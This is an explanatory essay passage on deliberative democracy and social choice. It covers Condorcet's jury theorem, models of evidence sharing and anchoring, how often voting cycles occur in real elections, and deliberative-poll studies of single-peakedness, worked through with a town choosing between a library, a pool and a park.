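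Real negotiators may also be reluctant to move far from what is already on the table. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* gives the example of a research lab where a professor drafts a rule and pairs of students revise it, but hesitate to make large edits. In the model, outcomes lie on a line, and each member shifts her stated position a fraction λ of the way towards the current outcome before bargaining. The new outcome is then

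(1 − λ) × median + λ × current outcome.

With λ = 0.5, the two members who would have moved the park's budget from 0 to 3 move it only to 1.5.

Anchoring makes the opening proposal matter for longer. In a town split evenly between two extremes, an average of 12.5% of the difference between two opening proposals remains after three rounds without anchoring, compared with 42% when λ = 0.5. But in the long run anchoring never raises the expected cost and often lowers it, because one unusual pair can no longer move the outcome far. If favourites are spread evenly along the line, long-run distortion is 1.14 without anchoring and at most 1.06 with λ = 0.5. The worst-case distortion stays at about 1.207 however strong the anchoring is. In a town that holds only a few rounds, anchoring would prolong the influence of the opening proposal without lowering the expected cost much.

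As in the original process, members reveal their wishes only to their partners, and the organiser needn't know everyone's position. In the model, everyone is equally drawn to the current outcome, which seems unlikely to be true of the person who wrote it.

### Small groups and strong feelings

Bargaining in pairs works best when there are outcomes in between, but the town may have only its three buildings. In *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025), Goel, Goyal and Munagala keep the list of options fixed. Many randomly chosen groups of k members each discuss two options and report which they prefer. Copeland's rule then combines the reports by picking the option that wins the most pairwise contests.

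In the averaging model, a group picks the option with the smaller total distance to its members, which can reverse the result of a vote. The library lost 51 to 49 because the residents who slightly prefer the pool outnumber those who love the library. But in a group of three, one library enthusiast outweighs two people who barely care, so the group picks the pool only if all three members prefer it. This happens in about 13% of random groups, and the library wins in the other 87%.

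Goel and colleagues also study a random-choice model, in which each option's chance of winning in a group is proportional to the total strength of feeling behind it. Their guarantees improve with group size:

| Group size | Averaging | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.414 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.31 |
| 4 | – | 1.91 |

Groups of three are enough to bring distortion below 3, the lower limit for rules that use only rankings and no chance. In the random-choice model, groups of four bring it below 2.11, the lower limit for rules that use rankings and chance. In both models distortion approaches 1 as groups grow, but Goel and colleagues cite research suggesting that conversation gets worse in groups of more than eight.

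Restricting each discussion to two options is important. Suppose instead that every group considers all the options and names one. Each group might have a pet project that suits its own members slightly better than the park but is far worse for everyone else. Every group would then name its pet project instead of the park, even though the park would cost the town only about a third as much as any of these projects.

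The rule that combines the reports uses only each group's preferred option, so nobody has to tell the organiser how strongly she feels as a number. But the three members of each group must still know how strongly they feel, convey it honestly and compare their feelings on a common scale. Robbins thought this comparison impossible. Goel and colleagues show that their guarantees weaken as group decisions respond less to strength of feeling. Exaggeration has a similar effect. If the 51 who slightly prefer the pool all argue as if they cared as much as the library's supporters, each group follows its majority, and the pool wins in 51.5% of groups.

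## The epistemic view: there is a better answer after all

Defenders of the epistemic view reject the assumption that there is no correct ranking to find. When a resident says the library matters more than the pool, her neighbours can ask whether she is right as well as how strongly she feels. Defenders think that whether she is right usually has an answer. They consider a collective ranking justified if the community reached it in a way that tends to find the better outcome.

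### Preferences that rest on beliefs

Some of the town's disagreement comes from mistaken beliefs about the buildings, and discussion or later events can correct those beliefs. If most of the disagreement is of this kind, the residents want much the same things and differ about how to get them.

Mulligan argues that there is often a better answer even when a dispute looks like a clash of tastes. He imagines a new country deciding which side of the road to drive on. There seems to be no right answer until somebody points to evidence that driving on the left causes fewer accidents. A voter could still prefer driving on the right, perhaps because it would be easier for foreign tourists, but Mulligan thinks that anyone who gives such a reason is treating the question as having better and worse answers. He also thinks that people who oppose climate policy mostly doubt that the climate is changing,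 so their dispute with its supporters is about a fact.

A right answer can be moral as well as scientific. People on both sides of the abortion debate think their opponents are wrong about morality, and few would call their disagreement a difference of taste. *A model of deliberative and aggregative democracy* (Perote-Peña and Piggins, 2013) starts from Joshua Cohen's epistemic theory of democracy, which assumes that correct choices exist independently of what people judge and how they vote. Mulligan classes Estlund, who raised the coin-flip objection to proceduralism, as a hybrid theorist. Estlund wants a democratic procedure to be fair and to do better than chance at finding good decisions.

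If there are correct answers, votes can be evidence about them. Mulligan cites research suggesting that citizens tend to vote for what they think is good for the country, not for their own advantage. That makes a ballot look more like a judgment than a statement of personal preference. But two people can both vote for the common good and mean different things by it, so this research doesn't show that voters are all trying to answer the same question.

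### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem is about a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, that p is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of voters n, that chance is

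Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

| Each voter is right | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 75.3% | 97.9% |
| 51% of the time | 51.5% | 52.7% | 58.0% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 24.7% | 2.1% |

With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right almost 98% of the time. But if they are each right only 40% of the time, perhaps because most have heard the same false rumour, the majority is almost always wrong, and adding voters makes it even more likely to be wrong.

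The theorem also depends heavily on voters judging independently. Suppose the 101 voters copy three local newspapers, with about a third following each, and each newspaper is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right 64.8% of the time, as if only three people had voted.

Shared evidence causes a similar problem. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that jurors in a courtroom respond to one body of evidence, not directly to the defendant's guilt, so misleading evidence can mislead them all. Suppose a consultant's report on the pool points to the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each of 101 residents has a 60% chance of reading it correctly. Their majority is right 88% of the time, and adding more residents can't raise that above 90%.

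In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) see a basic tension between the theorem's two assumptions. This tension might arise because the reports and newspapers that make residents better informed also give them the same errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups follows only from unjustified premises, but they keep the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable.

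Voters who all want the correct answer may also have a reason to vote against their own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a vote matters only when it decides the result, and that a voter can learn something from being in that position. If a jury needs unanimity to convict, a juror's vote matters only when the other eleven have voted guilty. She may reasonably decide that they are more likely to be right than she is, and vote guilty despite her doubts. If all twelve reason this way, their votes no longer carry the information the theorem relies on.

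### One formula, two justifications

Condorcet wanted to extend this reasoning to three or more options. The economist Peyton Young worked out the general solution in the 1980s, and his *Optimal Group Decisions* (1994) explains it without much technical detail.

With two options, the method compares how likely the actual votes would be if each option were the correct one. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. A vote of 55 to 45 is then about 58 times as likely if the majority is right as if it is wrong, because each vote in the margin of ten multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The town's residents preferred the pool to the library by 51 to 49. If each of them were right 60% of the time, the pool would be only 2.25 times as likely as the library to be the better choice.

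For longer rankings, Young assumes that each voter orders each pair of options correctly with the same probability p, above one half, and that all these judgements are independent. Let s(R) be the number of the voters' pairwise opinions that agree with a ranking R, and M the total number of such opinions. If R is the true ranking, the probability of the actual votes is proportional to

pˢ⁽ᴿ⁾ · (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ˢ⁽ᴿ⁾.

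Since p is larger than 1 − p, this likelihood is highest for the ranking that agrees with the most opinions. Kemeny's rule chooses the same ranking, because it picks the one that overrules the fewest opinions. Under these assumptions, it therefore gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true ranking.

Young applies the method to the 60-member cycle for which the Schulze method and Kemeny's rule both gave the ranking BCA. In his version, A is hiring more police, B is longer prison sentences and C is training for ex-convicts. The voters judge which reduces crime most per dollar. BCA agrees with 104 of their 180 opinions and ABC with 100, so BCA is the best estimate. If the voters instead disagreed about what prisons are for, the same calculation would give BCA as the closest compromise between them, without assuming that there is a right answer.

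The agreement between the two readings is limited to whole rankings, however. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that the Borda count is sometimes a better guide to the single best option. The town's ballots are an example. If all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, we can find the chance that a building is best by adding up the probabilities of the two rankings that put it first:

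| Each pairwise opinion is right | Library is best | Pool is best | Park is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of the time | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| 60% of the time | 0.3% | 61% | 39% |

BCA is the most likely ranking in both rows. The next most likely are CBA and CAB, which both put the park first. If the residents are poor judges, those two have a higher combined probability than the rankings that put the pool first. A town that believed in a correct answer would therefore need to know how good its residents' judgement was before it could choose between the pool and the park.

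It would also have to know what kinds of mistakes voters make. Pitis and Zhang report a proof by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that every scoring rule, including the Borda count and the count of first choices, gives the best estimate under some model of voters' errors. The old dispute over which rule to use therefore becomes a dispute over which model of error is right. In principle this is easier to settle, because researchers can compare past votes with the right answers, but only for questions that had a right answer that later became known.

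### When discussion spreads the evidence

The jury theorem leaves out conversation, which is likely to make voters' errors less independent but can also let them share what they know. Several models of whether conversation makes a group more accurate give different results, mainly because they use different assumptions about what happens when people talk.

Perote-Peña and Piggins make the most favourable assumption, which is that three options have a correct ranking and that whenever people in a discussion group disagree about how to rank two of them, those who are right persuade the others. The only obstacle is that people may refuse to talk to anyone whose ranking differs too much from their own. At the start, at least one person holds each of the six possible rankings.

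If people talk only to those who already agree with them, nothing changes, and no scoring rule can guarantee the right choice. If they will talk to anyone whose ranking differs from theirs on no more than two pairs, everybody ends up with the correct ranking, and almost any scoring rule works. The intermediate case, in which they accept a difference on only one pair, is the most interesting. There is then exactly one way to guarantee the right choice:

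1. People with the same favourite meet first.
2. People with the same least favourite option then meet.
3. The community chooses the option that the fewest people rank last.

Suppose ACB is the correct ranking of the town's buildings. After the first round, the library's supporters all hold ACB, the park's hold CAB and the pool's hold BAC. The first two groups both rank the pool last, so they meet, and the park's supporters also adopt ACB. The pool's supporters never meet anyone who could correct them about the pool. But nobody now ranks the library last, so it wins under the third step. A count of first choices would still pick the pool if its supporters were a majority. The library is also no longer guaranteed to win if the order of the meetings is reversed. So even when the correct view prevails in every discussion, the result can depend on who meets whom and how they vote afterwards.

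*Voting, deliberation and truth* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2016) presents a model based on the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. In the model, members of a group who have all seen the same evidence vote on a yes-or-no question. Each member then adjusts her confidence in her answer according to how the others voted, giving more weight to those she considers reliable. They repeat this until they agree. The conversation between votes brings out no new evidence, but it helps members judge one another's reliability.

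If everyone is equally reliable and better than chance, and the others recognise this, the majority in the first vote always wins, and everyone becomes certain of its answer whether or not it is right. Deliberation is then exactly as accurate as voting, and its only benefit is consensus. A jury that began 11 to 1 for conviction would convict, unlike the jury in the film. The certainty is also hard to justify, because members treat each round of votes as fresh, independent evidence, although the later votes already reflect the earlier ones.

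Discussion can improve accuracy when some members are more reliable than others, because it helps the group learn whom to trust. In one set of simulations, two thirds of the members were right 60% of the time and the rest 75%. Their initial ability to judge one another was measured on a scale from 0 (random guesses) to 1 (perfect knowledge). In groups of 27, deliberation beat majority voting when this ability was above about 0.5, and voting did better when it was below.

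*You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models people who do share evidence, but selectively. Each item of evidence supports one of two options, and the option with more items is the better one. Each person starts with a random sample of the evidence and supports whichever option has more items in that sample. In every round, those who disagree with the current majority reveal all their evidence for their own side, hoping to correct the others. Those in the majority see nothing to correct, so they stay silent.

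Suppose there are five items for the library and four for the pool. Two residents each hold two for the library and one for the pool, so they support the library. A third holds one for the library and two for the pool. She reveals her two items for the pool, which the others hadn't seen, so each of them now has three for the pool and two for the library. All three agree on the pool and the discussion ends, although the library is better.

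This is not a rare accident. Bauer and Haret prove that in very large groups the outcome depends on how much people know at the start. The table applies their theorem to 100 items of evidence, 60 of them for the library, when everyone starts with the same odd number of items:

| Items each person starts with | Majority before discussion | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | Library | Pool | Pool |
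| 41 to 63 | Library | Pool | Library |
| 69 or more | Library | Library | Library |

In a large group, the pool's supporters together hold all 40 items for the pool, and they reveal them all. If everyone started with 39 items or fewer, nobody can have 40 for the library, so everybody switches to the pool and nobody has a reason to reveal the evidence for the library. If people start with more, a few still support the library, and as the new minority they reveal all 60 items for it. Bauer and Haret admit that the first row may be the most realistic, since few people know 40% of everything relevant before they form an opinion.

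Discussion can work better when evidence for the better option is harder to find, because that option's supporters then start as a minority, and in the model the minority speaks up. The model leaves out lying and the possibility that people reject what they hear. The harm comes from the rule about who speaks, which a chair could change by asking people on both sides to say what they know. If everyone revealed everything, the whole group would choose correctly.

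In an earlier paper, *Deliberation as Evidence Disclosure*, Chingoma and Haret look for a guarantee that holds however the evidence is distributed, as long as the group has all of it and no two people hold the same item. If people speak up only for a favourite they consider strictly better than the current leaders, the best option needs at least n times as much evidence as the runner-up in a group of n, or 100 times as much for the town's 100 residents. This is a worst case, but it shows how little can be guaranteed without knowing how the evidence is distributed.

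### When the minority isn't mistaken

All these models assume that a correct answer exists. If the residents simply want different things, the models still produce a supposedly correct answer, which is a problem for the epistemic view.

The jury theorem assumes that people disagree because some of them are mistaken. If the pool is the right choice, the 49 residents who prefer the library are wrong. Whether that is true affects what they are owed, because a juror who gets the facts wrong isn't owed a compromise on the verdict, while a resident with different needs may be owed a compromise or the next project.

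The model's answer also becomes more certain as the community grows, even if the percentage split stays the same. Suppose 100,000 people split 51% to 49% for the pool. If each person is right 51% of the time, the pool is almost certainly the better choice, but if each is right only 49% of the time, the library almost certainly is. And if there is no better choice, and each person simply has a 51% chance of wanting the pool, we should expect the same ballots. We can't tell from the votes which of these three descriptions is true.

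Later evidence might show that a jury's verdict was wrong, and enough such evidence can show how often juries are wrong. In Young's example, members of a central bank predict whether inflation will exceed a target. Two have been right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time, so the best rule gives each of the first two about 5.4 times as many votes as each of the others. The bank can calculate this because inflation figures come out every month or so. The town has no such figures to show whether it should have cared more about swimmers or readers, so it could never correct an estimate of the "true" ranking of the buildings. Such an estimate treats disagreement as noise, as do some methods of training AI systems on human preferences.

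Mulligan applies the epistemic view to an imagined woman, Sally, who has thought carefully about abortion and reached a firm opinion. He thinks that if the government offered her the power to set the policy alone, she should refuse, even if she expects the majority to vote the other way, because the majority is more likely to be right than she is. That is good advice if there is a right answer and most voters are competent. But a resident might want the library because her children have nowhere quiet to study. If 51 of her neighbours would rather swim, she may have good reason to accept the vote now that she knows what they want, but the vote doesn't show that she was wrong to want the library.

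### Separating facts from values

A defender of the epistemic view can reply that the question should be split in two. The residents could first settle what each building would cost, how many people would use it and who they would be. These questions have answers, so the town can listen to experts and give more weight to people with good track records. The residents would then decide how much each of these things matters, and could use a fair compromise to do so.

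Splitting a question into parts can make a majority much more likely to answer it correctly. Suppose everyone agrees that the town should build the pool if and only if it would pay its way and the site has good drainage. Both conditions are true, and each of 101 residents has a 60% chance of being right about each, independently. Only about 36% of them will believe both, so a direct vote on the pool would fail more than 99% of the time. If they vote on the two conditions separately, the majority is right about both 96% of the time. Perote-Peña and Piggins cite work by Luc Bovens, Wlodek Rabinowicz and List that broadly agrees that voting on the premises tracks the truth better than voting on the conclusion.

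The town can't do this with rankings alone. A resident who ranks the pool first may love swimming or may have misread the budget, and her ballot is the same either way. The town would have to ask about beliefs and priorities separately. A resident who wants the pool might then exaggerate how many people would use it. Checking forecasts against results discourages this, since a resident who exaggerates loses influence next time. But the town will see results only for the building it chooses, and for the other two it would have to rely on the experience of similar towns.

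Separating facts from values completely is much harder, because people with different values also disagree about which facts are relevant. One resident wants to know how many visits each building gets, and another wants to know how many visitors have nowhere else to go. Both numbers could be correct and still support choosing different buildings.

Mulligan has two ways to bring this remaining disagreement under the epistemic view. The first is to find a goal so general that everyone shares it, such as justice. All the residents may want the just choice, and he thinks this is enough to make their dispute a search for the truth. But two people can agree on the word and disagree about everything it requires, as Ottonelli and Porello found with "gender equality". Agreeing on the word doesn't give the town a test that could show either of them to be wrong. Some philosophers think moral questions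 have correct answers whether or not anyone can test them, and nothing here refutes that. But without a test, the town can't measure its residents' competence on such questions, and the jury theorem doesn't support the majority unless there is a reason to think p is above one half.

He also suggests treating the fair collective ranking as the truth, and each resident's ranking as a noisy judgement about it. This only works if the town already knows which ranking is fair, and supporters of different voting rules disagree about that.

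Mulligan concedes that the search for truth can't settle every choice. He believes in value pluralism, the view that there are several real goods that can conflict and can't be compared on a common scale. In an example he takes from the philosopher Sterling Lamprecht, a military commander can protect either the cathedral at Chartres or the lives of some of his soldiers. According to a pluralist, there would be no correct decision even if the commander knew every relevant fact. Mulligan allows that the choice between a library and a ballet company may be a conflict of this kind. He also doubts that a fair voting rule would settle such conflicts much better, because fairness may be just one more good to weigh against the others.

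## Does discussion make preferences easier to aggregate? The evidence

The town's residents can talk before they vote. Defenders of deliberation predict that talking will leave them disagreeing along only one line, which would rule out majority cycles. Researchers can test this prediction, but it matters less if cycles are already rare without organised discussion.

### How likely a cycle is in theory

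The usual calculation assumes that each voter is equally likely to hold any possible ranking, independently of the others. With three voters and three states there are 6³ = 216 possible profiles. Twelve of them produce a cycle, because there are two cyclic patterns and six ways to distribute the three rankings in each. The chance of a cycle is therefore 5.6%, and it grows with the number of voters and states. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, gives the chance that there is a Condorcet winner:

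| States | 3 voters | 15 voters | Very many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% | 91.8% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 84.0% | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| 7 | 76.1% | 65.4% | 63.1% |
| 10 | – | – | 51.1% |

Even in these figures, the chance of a cycle is below 25%, which is what it would be if every pattern of majorities were equally likely. Three states allow eight patterns, two of which are cycles. The chance is lower because a state that beats one rival is more likely than average to beat the other as well.

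Nobody thinks real voters are this random, and the assumption is the most pessimistic one. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, prove this for three states and very large groups, and conjecture that it holds for more states. If all rankings are equally likely, every pairwise contest is an exact tie in the population, so chance alone decides the winner in a particular group. But if the population leans even slightly one way on any pair, and its own majorities are consistent, the chance of a cycle approaches zero as the group grows.

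The result doesn't cover populations whose majorities already form a cycle, since a large sample will reproduce the cycle. It doesn't cover small groups either. In an example adapted from the paper, 51% of a population rank the states ABC, 24.5% CAB and 24.5% BCA. There is no cycle, because A narrowly beats C. But in a random group of 101 people, C beats A 42% of the time, which creates a cycle. In a random group of 100,001 this almost never happens.

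### Counting cycles in real preferences

The best recent evidence comes from *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), which uses surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. More than 424,000 respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like, and Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings into rankings. All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner, as did 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception, Peru in 2011, also had one after they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. They also checked all 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates and found a cycle in five. If every ranking had been equally likely, about 700 sets would have contained one.

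Cycles were rare even in very close elections. In the Dutch survey of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. If both results had gone the other way while D66 still beat GroenLinks, there would have been a cycle. The only strict ranking that counts towards both reversals is GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Few people put the party in the middle last, and only 50 of the 938 respondents held this ranking.

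This is a loose form of single-peakedness, and it seems to be enough. In about half of the elections, Barbaro and Kurella needed three underlying dimensions to describe how people rated the parties, so voters did not fall neatly along a left-right line. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports that in two Irish contests from 2002, each with nine candidates, making the ballots single-peaked would have meant discarding more than 95% of them.

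Ranked ballots from political elections give similar results to surveys. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones. But only 73.6% of 22,309 online polls had one. Some of the polls without a winner may have had ties instead of cycles, since ties are most likely when few people vote.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* covers a more varied collection of "elections". Of these, 86% had a Condorcet winner, and another 8% had an option that never lost a pairwise contest but tied at least one. Among the city rankings, only 37% had a Condorcet winner. The collection includes motor races and music charts, so not all of it records preferences. But it does show that the low rates of cycling in national politics don't necessarily hold for every kind of ranking.

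How ties are treated matters for parties too. Barbaro and Kurella cite a study by Desai and Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections, which found that in most of them no party strictly beat all the others, but in every one at least one party lost to none of the others.

Elections may also be the wrong place to look. Voters choose among a few familiar parties already arranged roughly from left to right, while members of a committee or parliament can keep proposing new options. Harrison-Trainor lists apparent cycles in the American House of Representatives and in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) notes that research has concentrated on large elections, leaving too little evidence about groups of other sizes. A town meeting of 100 people choosing between new proposals is one of the less studied cases.

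The town's original problem was that its rules disagreed, which is more common in practice than a cycle. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, the Condorcet winner became the largest party in only 61% of parliamentary elections under proportional representation, whereas 93.4% of Borda count winners were also Condorcet winners. Complete rankings depend more on the rule than winners do. In the mixed collection, most pairs of rules that often chose the same winner produced only weakly related rankings below it.

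List and his co-authors respond to the objection that cycles are too rare for preventing them to be a good reason to hold a discussion. They argue that it is still worth knowing what keeps cycles rare, and whether a community would stay consistent if its members' preferences had been somewhat different. In a passage quoted in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Ingham similarly argues that Arrow's theorem threatens the populist idea of legitimacy even if cycles never occur.

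### Thirteen issues, before and after a weekend of discussion

List and colleagues carried out the first large test. They measured proximity to single-peakedness, which is the largest share of members whose rankings all fit one line. The town scored 0.80 before its discussion and 1 afterwards. Richard Niemi's 1969 simulations, described in Feld and Grofman's *Partial single-peakedness* (1986), showed that majorities are more likely to be consistent when this share is higher.

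When members rank the states without ties, the measure is always above zero. Of the k! possible strict rankings of k states, 2ᵏ⁻¹ fit any given line, so some line always fits at least 2ᵏ⁻¹/k! of the members. This minimum is two thirds for three states, one third for four and 13% for five, though ties can push the score below it.

The data came from nine deliberative polls. In each one, a random sample of the public received balanced briefing papers and then spent a weekend talking in small groups and questioning experts. Trained moderators tried to keep anyone from dominating the discussion without steering the groups towards agreement. Participants ranked the same options before and after.

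Six of the polls were for electricity companies in Texas, which wanted to know how the public would prefer to meet demand for power and, in three of the polls, which goals it cared about most. The others dealt with Australia's head of state, the British monarchy and, in New Haven, Connecticut, the future of the airport and whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue. The polls covered thirteen issues in all, which List and colleagues grouped by salience, meaning how much public attention each had already received.

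| Salience | Issues | Share fitting one line before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: electricity policies, revenue sharing | 7 | 0.486 | 0.627 | +0.141 |
| Moderate: electricity goals | 3 | 0.308 | 0.424 | +0.116 |
| High: airport, Australian head of state, British monarchy | 3 | 0.751 | 0.745 | −0.006 |
| All | 13 | 0.506 | 0.607 | +0.101 |

Across the ten issues of low or moderate salience, the average rise was 0.134. The largest rise was on revenue sharing in New Haven, from 0.515 to 0.803. Its four options had an obvious order, from full local control through voluntary agreements and state incentives to compulsory sharing. That fits the idea that discussion helps people notice an existing dimension.

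List and colleagues expected little change on the prominent issues because people had already discussed them in daily life. This explanation is weaker than it looks, because the prominent issues had almost as much room to rise as the low-salience ones. All three prominent issues had three options, which guaranteed a score of at least about 0.67, apart from ties. List and colleagues also report an adjusted scale, where 0 is the minimum and 1 means that everyone fits. On that scale, the low-salience issues rose from 0.23 to 0.44, while the prominent ones slipped from 0.27 to 0.25.

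Agreement on first choices increased on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. List and colleagues measured it by adding up the squares of each option's share of first choices. In one Texas poll, the share of participants with a clear first choice who favoured energy conservation fell from 72% before discussion to 35% after. Yet the share of participants whose rankings fitted one line rose from 37% to 50%.

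Some of the measured rise, however, may only reflect people making up their minds. In three of the Texas polls, about a third of the participants had no clear first choice among the policies before the weekend, and nearly all of them had one afterwards. List and colleagues' definition requires a most preferred option, so people without one presumably counted as not fitting any line. If so, the score could rise just because more people had a first choice. Among people with a first choice, the share fitting the best line on these three issues would then have fallen from about 59% to 54%. By this stricter count, the share still rises clearly on six of the other seven issues of low or moderate salience. Forming a complete ranking is also useful, since a social welfare function needs one, but it is different from coming to see the choice as others do.

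### Learning, or something else?

If people become single-peaked by thinking about the issue, those who learn most should change most. List and colleagues could check this on ten issues, where the surveys included factual questions. Participants answered 22 percentage points more of these correctly after the weekend than before. List and colleagues then split each sample by how much people knew at the end:

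| Salience | Change among those who ended up knowing less | Change among those who ended up knowing more |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.133 | +0.209 |
| Moderate | +0.103 | +0.130 |
| High | −0.106 | +0.081 |
| All ten issues | +0.052 | +0.147 |

The share of participants who fitted a single line rose more among the better-informed half on every issue. This also helps explain the flat result on prominent issues, where a rise among the better informed cancelled out a fall among the rest. In Australia and on the New Haven airport issue, the line that fitted most of the less-informed participants changed during the weekend. Some had moved to the new line and others were still on the old one, so neither line fitted as many as before.

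Nobody assigned people to learn more, though, so those who did may have been more interested or better educated to begin with. List and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because the half that learned more and the half that learned less had almost the same score before discussion and differed by 0.121 afterwards. The possibility that people were copying political leaders is harder to rule out, since someone who follows the experts closely may also get better at noticing which options go together on each side of politics.

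The polls generally compared people only with their earlier selves, so reading the briefing papers or talking to friends beforehand could have caused the change. An experiment within the New Haven poll addressed this by having half of the participants discuss the airport first and then revenue sharing, while the other half took the topics in reverse order. In each group, the rise on revenue sharing came largely or entirely while that group was discussing it. This is good evidence that the weekend's sessions caused the rise, but it comes from only 132 people and from the issue whose options had the clearest natural order.

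The Australian poll also had a rough comparison group, made up of people who were interviewed but didn't attend. Participants moved from favouring a directly elected president to favouring one appointed by parliament, and the line that best fitted their rankings also changed. Neither changed in the comparison group, but its members had not been randomly assigned to stay away.

### There was no cycle to remove

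All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after discussion, as List and colleagues mention in a note. Discussion may have made cycles less likely, but it didn't eliminate any in this study.

In their tables, the option with the most first choices was also the Condorcet winner on every issue, both before and after discussion. These two rules chose different buildings for the town, but they would have agreed on all of these questions even without discussion. The weekends clearly affected what people wanted, since the winner changed on eight of the thirteen issues, but there was no disagreement between the two rules for discussion to resolve.

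A higher score does not establish meta-agreement either. List and colleagues chose each line because it fitted the most rankings, and did not ask participants what they thought the choice was about. For one Texas company's goals, the best line after discussion had this order: low cost, environmental quality, avoiding dependence on one resource, using renewables, and flexible production. It is hard to say what that line measures, and only 36% of participants' rankings fitted it.

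### Simulated discussions that create cycles

Computer simulations let researchers start with cycles and see whether discussion removes them. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated people who revise their rankings in response to one another in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*. When participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create inconsistent group preferences rather than remove them, whether or not the participants reached meta-agreement.

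For example, suppose three residents rank the buildings ABC, BAC and CAB. A beats both of the others, so there is no cycle. The resident with BAC then listens to the one with CAB, who disagrees with her about every pair. If she were completely convinced, she would adopt CAB, and C would win with two first choices out of three. But she is stubborn and moves only one step, swapping A and C. The rankings are now ABC, BCA and CAB, which form Condorcet's cycle.

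Rafiee Rad and Roy also question the focus on single peaks. Real people are often indifferent between options, as many of the Texans were. In their account, once ties are allowed, single-peaked rankings no longer guarantee coherent majorities, but "single-plateaued" rankings, in which a person can have several options tied for first, still do. Their simulated discussions tended to bring rankings closer to this form. But they argue that the usual story about meta-agreement doesn't explain why rankings should take it.

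In his University of Amsterdam master's thesis, *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, Sahrani (2025) replicated some of these results. He confirmed that discussion in the model can bring rankings closer to single-peaked, but pointed out that the model contains nothing corresponding to meta-agreement. The simulated people revise their rankings without any view about what the options are like. Participants can also gain by misrepresenting their rankings during the discussion.

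Sahrani's model builds on DeGroot's. People average their policy views with other people's, and do the same with their beliefs about where each candidate stands, so they can come to understand the choice in the same way. Sahrani set the model's parameters using data from America in One Room, a large deliberative poll in the United States. The model matched the observed changes better when influence was based on what he calls ego than when it was based on knowledge. In the model, discussion reduced the number of cycles and brought rankings closer to single-peaked.

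The second finding is less surprising than the first, since repeated averaging makes people more alike and very similar people can't form a cycle. Together, the two models show that the effect of discussion depends on how people respond to disagreement. Rafiee Rad and Roy's warning is about people who barely respond. The deliberative polls offer some reassurance here, because no cycle appeared after any of the thirteen discussions. But those discussions had moderators, balanced briefings and participants with no stake in winning the argument, and a heated meeting about an empty site may have none of these.

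### Two online polls with control groups

Newer polls have a randomly assigned control group, which most earlier ones lacked. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyses two that Stanford researchers ran online with Meta. The first, in 2022, was about bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, with 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls in 32 countries. The second, in 2023, was about generative AI, with 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls in four countries. Participants read briefing papers, talked in small groups run by an automated moderator and put questions to experts. The controls answered the survey twice but did none of this.

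Everyone rated proposals from 0 to 10. Goyal and colleagues asked whether discussion changes who is more in favour of a proposal than whom, which they call opinion mixing. They measured it with Kendall's τ, calculated over all pairs of people:

τ = (share of pairs still in the same order) − (share of pairs whose order has reversed).

If everyone becomes two points more favourable, τ is 1, because nobody has overtaken anybody else. Lower values mean more mixing.

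| | 2022: discussion | 2022: control | 2023: discussion | 2023: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Questions on which opinions spread out | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

Opinions mixed more in the discussion group than in the control group on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, but the effect was small. In 2022, about 62% of pairs kept their order in the discussion group, compared with about 65% in the control group. Most of the reordering would have happened without discussion, because people's ratings vary from one time to the next.

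The controls are even more useful for interpreting the spread of opinion. Answering the survey again, without discussion, brought opinions closer together on nearly every question. Without a control group, researchers could easily have credited discussion with that convergence. Discussion sometimes pulled people together more strongly than repetition did and sometimes drove them apart. This is also a reason for caution about the earlier polls, because nobody knows whether answering a ranking question twice without discussion also makes the answers fit a line better. The New Haven experiment suggests, though, that repetition can't explain the whole rise there.

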